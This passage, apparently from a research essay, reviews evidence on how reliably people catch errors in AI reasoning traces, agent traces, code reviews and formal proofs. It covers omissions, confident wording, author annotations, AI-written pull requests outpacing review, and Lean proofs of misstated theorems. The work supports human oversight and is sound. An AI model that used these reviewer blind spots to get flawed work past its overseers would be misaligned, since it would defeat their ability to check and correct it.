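Lim and colleagues planted errors that a reader could point to. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) also tested omissions. They asked 800 people to read one trace each, in which a model judged whether the behaviour shown in a picture and a short description was morally acceptable. Some traces were sound, while others contradicted themselves, included an invented detail or left out an important premise or step.

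People flagged 69.0 per cent of the contradictions and 66.3 per cent of the inventions, but only 39.4 per cent of the omissions. They also flagged 15.5 per cent of the sound traces. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a trace contains a contradiction, rather than being sound, by about 4.5. For an omission, it multiplies the odds by about 2.5.

The wording of the question may explain part of the difference. Park and colleagues asked, "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?", and a reader who noticed a gap might not have considered it either kind of error. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may also have thought the missing step too obvious to mention. People can disagree about which premises a complete argument must include, especially for moral judgements. But an overseer told to check for errors could interpret that instruction the same way, so this doesn't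 make the result much more reassuring.

The researchers gave the same task to six AI models, which also had the most trouble with omissions. When told simply to look for errors, the models found 31 per cent of the omissions. When given a list of the kinds of error to look for, they found 79 per cent, and the false-alarm rate stayed at 20 per cent. When the instructions concentrated on omissions, the models found 90 per cent but also flagged half of the sound traces, so a flag was weaker evidence of an error than it was with the list. Park and colleagues did not try the list on people. Doing so would be cheap and, given how much the wording mattered for the models, useful.

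Omissions were also the most common flaw in the six models' unaltered traces. An AI model classified most of these flaws, but human annotators agreed with it on 92 per cent of a sample. If the pattern holds for other subjects, experiments that plant only wrong numbers and false statements will overestimate how well people check real traces.

People also flagged fewer traces when the wording was more confident. They flagged 50.4 per cent of traces with cautious wording ("might", "perhaps"), 47.0 per cent with neutral wording and 40.5 per cent with confident wording ("definitely", "it is evident that"). Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording reduces scrutiny. However, these rates are well below the 58 per cent average for the three kinds of flaw, so they appear to include traces without flaws. Confident wording may have made people less willing to flag anything, without making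 them worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

### Longer traces

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of explanations. In this part of the study, 179 people estimated how likely it was that a language model had answered a question correctly. Some of the model's responses gave only an answer and a level of confidence, in about nine words. Others added a short explanation of 24 to 34 words or a long one of 64 to 115.

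People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If we pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random, participants rated the right one as more likely to be correct 57 per cent of the time with no explanation and 54 per cent of the time with a long one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they may have been unable to use the extra words. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a similar gap among 28 people predicting a model's answers to follow-up questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

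Extra length can sometimes help. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), people who read explanations on a screen judged a system's answers better with longer explanations than with concise ones. When people heard the explanations, the longer ones made their judgments worse. Limited memory could explain this difference, since only readers can look back.

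The long explanations in these studies would still fit in a paragraph, but *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used full reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1. High school graduates were given difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with the model's answers, half of which were wrong. The group that saw only the answers judged 53.8 per cent of them correctly, compared with 56.2 per cent for the group that also saw a summary of the reasoning and 60.4 per cent for the group that saw the whole trace.

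Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that explanations lead people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. But the figures from the exam problems suggest a slightly different effect. They imply that people rejected 47 per cent of the wrong answers when they saw no reasoning, 48 per cent with the summary and 45 per cent with the full trace, and wrongly rejected 39, 35 and 24 per cent of the right answers respectively. The full trace therefore seems to have made people more willing to accept right answers without helping them catch wrong ones. With only 25 people in each group and eight answers per person, though, chance could account for much of this.

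Nobody seems to have run the most direct experiment, which would plant the same errors in traces of, say, 10, 50 and 250 steps and count how many of them people find at each length. One difficulty is getting people to read the long version. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compares brief and extensive reasoning, but the model's full reasoning was so long that the "extensive" condition used a version condensed to three paragraphs. Another difficulty is choosing problems that are hard enough. *ReTrace* (2025) compares a raw trace with two ways of visualising it, but people judged 16 or 17 out of 18 answers correctly in every condition, which left little room for a difference to appear.

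Real traces can be far longer than the ones people have checked in controlled tests. The 13 traces in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) contained 2,030 sentences, an average of 156 per trace, while Lim's participants read about four steps. Nine experienced users told the researchers that long traces were repetitive, and said they lost track of which premises supported which conclusions, especially where the model corrected itself. Readers also have to remember which statements the model has withdrawn.

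Another trace in the same study, written by DeepSeek R1, contained a good example of a delocalised defect. In answering a question about a baseball player's statistics, the trace first gave some figures and marked them as uncertain. Later it repeated them as established facts, with no new evidence. A participant spotted the change using software that linked the related steps. The study did not measure how many such errors people find by reading alone.

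### Traces of what an agent did

An AI agent's trace records the actions it takes to carry out a task, such as searching websites, and its reasons for them. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies of how people check such traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, an agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong result. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which also affects the price.

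The last of the three studies gives something close to a detection rate. Participants judged finished tasks, half of which had wrong results. They had about five minutes for each task and could use the web. For half the tasks they had an ordinary trace with screenshots. For the rest they had a new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. The published accuracy figures imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong results with each, a detection rate of 54 per cent. They rejected two of the 24 correct results with the ordinary trace and none with the new interface.

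People who correctly rejected a result took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the ordinary trace. But people who accepted a wrong result were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. All of these differences are uncertain because there were so few participants. The high rate of missed errors is harder to dismiss, since the participants knew about agents, knew they were looking for mistakes and could search for the answer themselves.

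When participants explained why they had accepted a wrong result, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. In an earlier study in the series, which compared ways of summarising a trace, people caught 39 per cent of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's actions and 65 per cent with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the participants' comments. An agent can execute a step badly even when its plan is sensible, and a summary of the plan will not show the error.

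Omissions are a particular problem with agents because an agent could have done so many things. It might have stopped reading a page too early or never looked at a better source, and a list of its actions contains no entry for either. One participant trusted the agent to have searched thoroughly, saying, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." To check the search itself, an overseer would need some idea of what a thorough search involves, and might end up repeating much of it.

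All these methods also depend on the model writing down its reasoning. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing it down, which would leave an overseer with less reasoning to read and check.

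## What share of defects do code reviewers find?

Programmers routinely check one another's code, which is at least as intricate as most explanations. In code review, a developer proposes a change to a program, called a pull request on GitHub and similar sites, and a colleague reads it before it joins the shared code. The reviewer sees the old and new versions side by side, comments on particular lines, and either approves the change or asks for corrections. An overseer who must approve a code change written by an AI system does the same job.

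Code review used to be more formal. In 1976 Michael Fagan set out a procedure in which a team inspected code together at a meeting. Reviewers now usually work alone, at times they choose, and Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues warn in *Less is More* (2022) that findings about the older inspections may not apply to current reviews.

Modern code review software stores every comment along with the code it refers to. As a result, code review has probably left more evidence of people reading difficult text and deciding whether to accept it than any other kind of checking. For example, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*.

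Code review records leave out the defects that nobody noticed. Calculating a detection rate requires knowing how many defects were present, and researchers know that only if they planted the defects. In ordinary projects, a missed defect may surface months later or never. Counting reviewers' comments doesn't solve this, partly because most comments aren't about faults in what the program does. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cite earlier research in which 77 per cent of the issues reviewers raised concerned how easy the code would be to maintain.

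### Where the 400-line limit comes from

Programmers are often advised to review 200 to 400 lines of code at a time, go no faster than about 400 lines an hour, and stop after 60 to 90 minutes. The size limit comes from a study of Cisco programmers by SmartBear, which sold the review software they were using. Atlassian's *code review best practices* repeats the limit but credits it to Cisco. Jason Cohen, SmartBear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers carried out 2,500 reviews over ten months.

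SmartBear measured defect density, the number of defects that reviewers found per 1,000 lines of code. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, a summary from SmartBear's side, reports that density fell sharply when a review covered more than 200 lines. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the maximum.

The density figures from Cisco count only the defects that reviewers found, not those they missed. A reviewer who finds six defects in 200 lines scores 30 per 1,000 lines whether the code contained six defects or sixty. The figures therefore can't support the claim in SmartBear's *Best Practices for Code Review* that a review of 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should find 70 to 90 per cent of the defects.

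Defect density can also fall for reasons unrelated to how much a reviewer can take in. Conley, in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, noticed in the fuller account in SmartBear's book that reviewers found defects at a roughly constant hourly rate, whatever the size of the change. A reviewer who finds 15 defects in a one-hour review will have a density of 75 per 1,000 lines on a 200-line change and about 19 on an 800-line one. If both changes are equally buggy, she has found a smaller share of the defects in the larger one. But she also spent only a quarter as long on each line, and more time might have made up the difference. Small changes can also produce extreme densities, since one defect in 20 lines counts as 50 per 1,000 and one in 500 lines counts as 2.

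When reviewers found few defects per line in large changes, SmartBear concluded that they were missing many, but when the author had annotated the change beforehand, it took the same result to mean that authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes. SmartBear considered the possibility that the notes lulled reviewers into confirming whatever the author had told them, but rejected it after examining 300 annotated reviews, in which reviewers often argued with the notes or looked at other parts of the code. Conley found the lulling explanation more believable and wanted to know how often reviewers found defects in the annotated lines. Whether notes lull reviewers matters for overseers because an AI system can easily supply notes with every change it writes.

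The reasoning behind the time limit is also weak. The AgileConnection article argues that if nobody should review more than 400 lines, or go faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. But reading 400 lines within that speed limit takes at least an hour. The article's better argument is that performance at any concentrated task drops after 60 to 90 minutes.

The study had no control group, and its defect counts come from a sample of 300 reviews, 61 per cent of which found no defects. Controlled experiments are possible during live software development, as Porter et al. showed by randomly assigning one, two or four reviewers to each inspection team. Reviewers miss many defects in changes well below 400 lines, and the 400-line rule is not a measured limit on what they can check. The rule may still be useful because it discourages skimming.

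### Planted defects in short changes

Braz and colleagues asked 150 developers to review the same 160 lines of code, which registered new users for a web service. The code contained two well-known kinds of security flaw. If a database query failed, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. Some developers received no special instructions, while others were told to look for security problems, with or without a checklist.

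| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Only one of the 33 uninstructed reviewers noticed the logged password, and that reviewer worked at a bank that warned staff about exactly this mistake. In the three groups given instructions, 46 per cent found the password flaw and 62 per cent found the use of MD5. The share of flaws found was about four and a half times as high with instructions, at 54 per cent compared with 12 per cent without. Braz and colleagues report an eightfold increase in the chance of finding a vulnerability, but that figure is the ratio of the odds.

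The code was the same length and equally complicated for everyone, so the difference came from what reviewers were trying to do. Many who missed the password flaw said they had been focusing on other things, such as the code's structure. One who missed MD5 had assumed that someone else would assess security separately. An overseer asked to approve a change in general is in the same position as the first group, and may need to check separately for each kind of error that matters.

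Even the shorter checklist, which had items covering both flaws, made no significant difference once reviewers knew to look for security problems. More than half of the people who had it still missed the password. Lack of knowledge explains some of the failures, particularly with MD5, since a reviewer who doesn't know MD5 is weak can read its name without concern.

These figures may overstate the share of defects that reviewers in general find, because most of the 522 people who opened the experiment never finished it. The figures also don't measure false alarms. Reviewers got credit only for identifying the actual flaw, but those told to look for security problems may also have objected to more of the sound code.

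Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, tested whether the position of a defect matters. They gave 106 developers a change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, and asked them to review it as they normally would. The first and last files each contained a defect, and the researchers swapped these two files for about half of the participants. One defect was in a function that calculates a customer's discount. This is a shortened version:

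```java
// Level 1: no discount
// Levels 2 to 4: 10 per cent
// Level 5 and above: 25 per cent
double discount(int level) {
    double rate = 0;
    if (level > 2 && level < 5) {
        rate = 0.10;
    }
    if (level >= 5) {
        rate = 0.25;
    }
    return rate;
}
```

The first condition should include level 2, but `level > 2` leaves it out, so customers at that level get no discount. When the file came first, 34 of 56 reviewers (61 per cent) found the mistake, compared with 18 of 50 (36 per cent) when it came last. Fregnan and colleagues report this as "64 per cent lower odds" because the odds of finding the mistake fell from 34:22 to 18:32. The share of reviewers who found it fell by about two fifths.

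The other defect was a missing `break`, the instruction that tells a program to leave a list of alternatives once it has found the right one:

```java
switch (country) {
    case "Mexico":
        cost = cost * 1.35;
        break;
    case "UK":
        cost = cost * 1.27;
    default:
        cost = cost * 2;
}
```

The other defect doubles the cost of a delivery to the UK, because the program continues into the default case after calculating that cost. Reviewers found this defect 52 per cent of the time when its file came first and 43 per cent when the file came last, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows a position effect for one defect, but whether there is one for this defect remains uncertain.

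Finding either defect takes little working memory. A reader can find the first by comparing one comment with one condition a few lines below it, yet about half of the reviewers missed it, and 30 of the 106 found neither defect. Lapses in attention seem a more likely cause than limited working memory. The first file was visible on reviewers' screens for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1.

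Reviewers seem mostly unaware of this effect. After learning where the discount error was, 73 per cent said its position had not influenced whether they found it. Developers are more worried when asked about review in general. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) surveyed 1,355 developers and found that 64 per cent were concerned that the usual alphabetical order of files might make them miss bugs, while only 10 per cent thought it was the best order.

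The two experiments give mixed support to the advice to review slowly. Reviewers who took longer were more likely to find the logged password, but time made no significant difference for MD5 or for either defect in the five-file change. More time presumably helps when a reviewer would recognise the problem on reaching it, but it can't make up for missing knowledge, and a reviewer may spend it on the wrong file.

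### Bugs that surface later

Researchers can measure detection rates directly by planting defects, but only for a few short pieces of code. Project histories cover far more code, but researchers have to infer what reviewers missed. They usually start from a bug fix, identify the lines it removed or replaced, and find the earlier change that last touched those lines. If a reviewer approved that change, the researchers count the review as having missed a bug.

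Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality*, applied this method to a year of work at Mozilla. Of 28,127 reviews, 54 per cent had approved a change that the researchers later linked to a bug. The median change was 34 lines long.

The 46 per cent is the share of reviews that missed no defects, whereas the detection rate depends on how many defects the changes contained before review. If every change contained exactly one defect, reviewers found 46 per cent of them. If every change contained three, and reviewers had the same independent chance of catching each, that chance was about 77 per cent. If only 54 per cent of the changes contained any defect, reviewers may have found none.

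The 54 per cent figure is also uncertain. Mozilla's tracking system doesn't separate bugs from requests for new features, so Kononenko and colleagues had to treat every recorded change as a bug fix. In a sample they checked, 9 per cent of the changes that the method identified as causing bugs had been edited only in their formatting, comments or blank lines. Both problems raise the figure, while unreported bugs lower it.

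Reviewers at Mozilla were more likely to miss a bug in larger changes and in changes spread over more files. This would happen even if size had no effect on reviewers, because larger changes tend to contain more defects. A reviewer who catches 70 per cent of defects, however long the change is, will miss something in 30 per cent of changes that contain one defect and in 83 per cent of changes that contain five. The pattern is often taken as proof that size overwhelms reviewers, but Mozilla's figures don't show whether reviewers also catch a smaller share of the defects in larger changes.

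Workload is more informative, because the length of a reviewer's queue has less to do with how many defects a given change contains. Kononenko and colleagues found that reviewers with more requests waiting missed bugs more often, even after accounting for the size of the change. But their statistical models explained less than a fifth of the variation, so factors outside the models account for most of the difference between good and bad reviews.

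*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) used later bug fixes to study file order in 330,343 pull requests. About 56.7 per cent of files in first position later needed a bug fix, compared with 61.5 per cent of files in thirtieth position. Fregnan and colleagues found a much larger difference for the discount error. The files in first and thirtieth position also come from different kinds of change, since only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth.

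Pull requests of around ten files had the lowest rate of later bugs, while very small and very large ones had higher rates. This counts against the rule that smaller is always safer. Rahman and colleagues suggest that a very small change may not give reviewers enough context. Another possibility is that programmers make many small changes to code that is already causing trouble, which would raise the bug rate for small changes however well they were reviewed.

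Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more review comments were no less likely to need a later fix. Difficult files probably get more comments and contain more bugs, so comments may still be useful. But an organisation can't treat many comments as evidence that reviewers have caught the defects.

### Defects spread across a program

All four planted defects were visible within a single file. Delocalised defects, which reviewers can find only by connecting separate parts of the code, should be harder to find, and working memory limits should matter more in finding them. Baum and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment on code review. According to Fregnan and colleagues' summary, developers' working memory capacity was associated with finding delocalised defects but only weakly with finding other kinds. This fits the program-tracing experiments, in which people confused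 the values of different variables, although a correlation can't show that memory was the cause.

Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, found a similar pattern in a working project, the open-source operating system Chromium OS. They compared 516 reviews that caught a security flaw with 374 that missed one. Reviewers tended to catch flaws that are visible in a few lines of code, such as a miscalculation of how much memory some data needs. They tended to miss flaws that take wider knowledge of the program to spot, such as one part of the program releasing a piece of memory that another part is still using.

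(The 516 and 374 do not imply a detection rate of 58 per cent. Paul and colleagues found the first group by searching review comments and the second by tracing flaws recorded in a bug tracker, so the proportion between them reflects how they searched.)

Reviewers were also less likely to catch a flaw when the change involved more directories, the folders that hold a program's files. Limiting the number of lines in a change does little to solve this problem. A ten-line change can break an assumption in a file that it doesn't touch and the reviewer may never open. Splitting a large change into several small requests could make a flaw harder to catch if two conflicting lines end up in different requests.

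Experience doesn't reliably prevent these misses. At Mozilla, people who had completed more reviews missed fewer bugs. But Paul and colleagues were surprised to find that in Chromium OS, more experienced reviewers were more likely to miss a security flaw. This may be because projects give their most experienced reviewers the hardest changes, or too many changes. In the two planted-defect experiments, where everyone reviewed the same code, years of professional experience made no significant difference.

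### When AI writes more than people can review

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company was labelling about 90 per cent of its pull requests as written by AI.

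The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. The company coped mainly by adding automated reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
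| A written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The figure in the third row stayed at 50 per cent even though what reviewers did changed a lot. Since each reviewer had twice as many requests, the typical reviewer approved about twice as many without comment, while still commenting on about three a month. Because the total number of requests had tripled, the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

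Reviewers were at least as careful with AI-written code as with other code. When He and colleagues compared requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to acceptance. Zhong and colleagues likewise found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8 per cent more rounds of comments on AI-written code. Scrutiny at the company declined across its work as a whole.

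Despite this, the usual signs of trouble did not increase. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of pull requests. In the week or two after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same codebase than a new feature.

One reading is that the company lost little by reviewing less. If most review comments concern maintainability, many of the missing ones would never have prevented a failure. The automated reviewers may have caught some of the defects that people would have found. An approval without comment can also follow a careful reading, since a reviewer who finds nothing wrong has nothing to write. (An audit of whether staff understand AI-written work could help to distinguish careful silence from skimming.)

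Alternatively, the measures may have been too crude to show the damage. Teams revert a change when it causes obvious trouble, but a subtle defect may go unnoticed for much longer than two weeks. The follow-up measure also counts only fixes by the original author, not those by colleagues. He et al. point out that the AI label may favour safer changes, and that their measures miss service failures and code that becomes harder to maintain. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop.

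We would also expect flat figures for reverts and fixes if reviewers had only ever caught a small share of the serious defects. Suppose they used to find 20 per cent of them and now find 10 per cent. The share that gets through would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, an increase of only one eighth, which crude measures could easily miss. If they had been finding 80 per cent and now found 40, three times as many defects would get through, and the company would probably have noticed. Given these results, a collapse from a high detection rate is unlikely, but a low rate could have halved. The company could find out whether its reviewers' detection rate is high or low by planting a few known defects in ordinary pull requests, counting how many the reviewers catch, and removing any they miss before release.

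## How reliably do mathematicians check proofs, and what does proof software leave to them?

A mathematical proof ought to be easier to check than a code change, because each step either follows from what came before or doesn't, and in principle everything the reader needs is on the page. But mathematicians rarely check every step, and nobody seems to have measured what share of the errors in research papers they find. Software can now check every step, however long the proof, but a person still has to make sure that it has checked the right theorem.

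### How mathematicians read a proof

For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber watched eight mathematicians think aloud while they judged arguments in number theory. The first four arguments, supposedly by students, all claimed to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n. One was valid and three contained serious logical errors. Six of the eight mathematicians finished all four in under ten minutes, and Weber describes the mathematicians as able to judge such arguments successfully. In an earlier study, undergraduates initially judged the same arguments at chance level.

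The mathematicians then read harder arguments, at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. Five of the eight got through only two of these in 45 minutes, so the time per argument rose from two or three minutes to more than 20.

The mathematicians did more than test each line in order. Sometimes they reasoned formally and constructed a small proof of their own to justify a step. At other times they reasoned more loosely or tried examples. Examples can settle a question quickly. If a proof relied on the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime, a reader who tried n = 40 would get 1,681, which is 41 × 41, and would know the claim was false. But the claim holds for every n from 0 to 39, so a reader who tried only the first dozen numbers would feel reassured about a false statement.

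Reading line by line is also harder than it sounds, because authors often don't say why a line follows. The reader has to supply the missing principle and then decide whether it is true. Weber describes an earlier study in which 13 mathematics undergraduates read a flawed proof. Six (46 per cent) rejected it, but only two (15 per cent) did so because they found a real flaw.

A paper submitted to a mathematics journal often has only one expert referee, who typically doesn't read it line by line. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024) reports this from interviews with 87 journal editors and eight people who work for publishers. Referees check the key places in the argument in detail, along with anything that looks suspicious. They also consider who wrote the paper, although a good reputation counts only in the areas where the author earned it. In a small survey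 that Greiffenhagen cites, only half of 13 editors expected referees to check every detail. A proof published in a good journal may therefore have been checked by only one referee, and only in part.

Selective reading is sensible when time is short, and an experienced referee probably has a better idea of which steps matter than the students who disagreed about four-step reasoning traces. But it can miss an error in a step that both the author and the referee considered routine, and authors deliberately leave out such steps to keep the proof short enough to follow.

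Greiffenhagen reports that referees seldom find a plain mistake. More often they reach a passage they can't follow and ask the author to fill the gap. The author usually can, but occasionally withdraws the paper instead. Two referees spent a whole summer on Andrew Wiles's 1993 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailing him questions daily. One question exposed a gap that took Wiles about a year to repair.

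No one knows how many errors get past referees. Greiffenhagen repeats an editor's half-joking estimate that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed, and mentions a 1935 collection of 500 published errors, but neither shows what share of errors referees catch. The editors mostly expect other mathematicians to find the mistakes in important papers eventually. It took 11 years for Percy Heawood to find the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map. An overseer usually has to decide much sooner, and few explanations of an AI system's output will still have readers after that long.

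### Why mathematicians sometimes disagree

Mathematicians don't always agree on whether an argument is a proof. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports that 109 research mathematicians disagreed substantially about one argument in undergraduate calculus, which applied mathematicians were more likely to accept than pure mathematicians. This seems to conflict with the results of *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019), in which 94 mathematicians judged five arguments. Nearly all of them accepted the typical proofs, though they disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and another that relied on a computer.

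Both results can hold because the arguments were different. Weber and Czocher's typical proofs used standard methods, whereas the calculus argument seems to have been a borderline case. Most people who accepted it still did so after the researchers showed them an objection that other mathematicians had raised. If they had merely overlooked an error, many of them should have changed their minds. It seems more likely that they considered the gap small enough to leave to the reader. (They might also have been reluctant to back down, but they had been less confident than the people who rejected the argument.)

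Mathematicians disagree about the quality of even a celebrated short proof. Inglis and Aberdein (2014), in *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, had 112 mathematicians, many of them doctoral students, rate a one-paragraph proof about points and lines that a well-known anthology calls "simply the best". The largest group, of 51 people, rated it highly for precision. The other two groups, 61 people in all, gave it low ratings. All the participants were judging the proof's quality, not its validity, but a reader who finds a proof imprecise will presumably want more steps filled in.

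An organisation that asks two people to check an explanation should therefore decide beforehand how large a gap it will tolerate. Otherwise, when they disagree, it can't tell whether one missed something or the other has stricter standards. Agreement between checkers also has to be interpreted carefully. The mathematicians in Weber and Czocher's study agreed about valid proofs, which suggests that they rarely raise false alarms but doesn't show how many flawed proofs they would catch.

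### A proof too long for its referees

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges, which fills about 74 per cent of the space. Thomas Hales completed a proof in 1998, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 250 pages of text and three gigabytes of computer programs and data, because Hales split the problem into a very large number of cases and used computers to settle them.

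The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees to the proof. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain it was correct, but that they couldn't certify all of it and had run out of energy. The journal published the paper in 2005. The 99 per cent figure expressed the referees' confidence after finding no serious error, not a measurement of how often they detected errors. They had no way to calculate from the part they had checked how likely the rest was to be correct.

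Hales responded by organising a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the project took about 20 work-years and that the proof ran to about 500,000 lines. Few theorems could justify that much labour. AI has since greatly reduced the labour such projects require. Hales reports that in 2026 Anthropic's AI produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days.

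### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Lean is the most popular one among mathematicians. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013. Suppose someone wants to use Lean to prove that the square of an even number is even.

She first states in Lean that for every natural number n, if n is even, then n × n is even. Lean takes the meaning of "even" from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, which defines it as n = r + r for some number r. Next she writes the proof. If n = r + r, then n × n = (r + r) × n = r × n + r × n, so n × n is a number added to itself, which meets the definition. She can leave routine steps to commands that search for them, or have an AI system write the whole proof.

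Lean then expands her proof into a complete record, in which every inference refers to a rule or to something already proved. The last equality above uses the distributive law, which has its own proof in Mathlib. That proof relies on earlier results, and so on down to the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A small program called the kernel then checks each inference against a fixed set of rules and rejects the proof if any inference breaks them.

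Nobody has to trust the author, the search commands or the AI system, because the kernel checks what they produce. A kernel without bugs would find every invalid inference in a proof of any length, and a longer proof would only take more computing time. It would also reject almost every proof in a mathematics journal, because those proofs skip steps that someone has to fill in first.

People still have to make sure that the statement and its definitions mean what they should, that the proof adds no axioms of its own, and that the checking software works. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can show that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

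### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A number is perfect if it equals the sum of its proper divisors, meaning all its divisors except itself. The first perfect number is 6, which is 1 + 2 + 3. Every perfect number known to the ancient Greeks was even, and mathematicians have spent centuries looking for an odd one. Here is a short proof in Lean that an odd perfect number exists:

```lean
import Mathlib

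def IsPerfectNumber (n : ℕ) : Prop :=
  (∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d) = n

theorem odd_perfect_exists : ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ IsPerfectNumber n :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by simp [IsPerfectNumber]⟩
```

The theorem reads "there is a number n that is odd and perfect", and the last line proves it with n = 1. Every inference is valid, but the definition of "perfect" uses `divisors` instead of `properDivisors`, so it includes the number itself in the sum. The only divisor of 1 is 1, which makes 1 "perfect", while 6 no longer qualifies because 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 is 12. Someone who read only the theorem would miss the mistake but would notice it at once by testing the definition on 6, so the mathematicians' habit of trying examples is still useful here.

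Some misstated theorems do less harm because they are false and so have no proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so a version that doesn't require them to be positive is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

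A false version could still mislead people if someone proved its opposite. This nearly happened with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero. David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built the formal version of the function, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The zeta function has no value at the input 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so their construction assigns a value there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts that Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis did not exclude the input 1. The assigned value happens to be about −0.977. Had it been 0, the statement would have been false, and anyone could have "disproved" the Riemann hypothesis in a few lines. Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem, and the statement now excludes 1.

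The definitions behind a statement can be far longer than the statement. The Xena post describes a formal proof, by the company Axiom, of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the building blocks of a large class of algebraic structures. The statement depends on definitions in about 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. Reading all that code at 400 lines an hour would take 14 hours, and programmers miss defects even in 160 lines of code.

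Buzzard considers the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If a wrong definition had left a genuine group off the list, the theorem would have been false and the kernel would have rejected any proof. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition loose enough to let extra groups onto the list, because the theorem would still be true, though weaker than mathematicians believed.

A proof can also be sound but establish a different statement from the one the reader has in mind. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, nearly half of them with Lean code. Xena discusses 290 results with code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but an overseer who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume so.

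### Checking the checker

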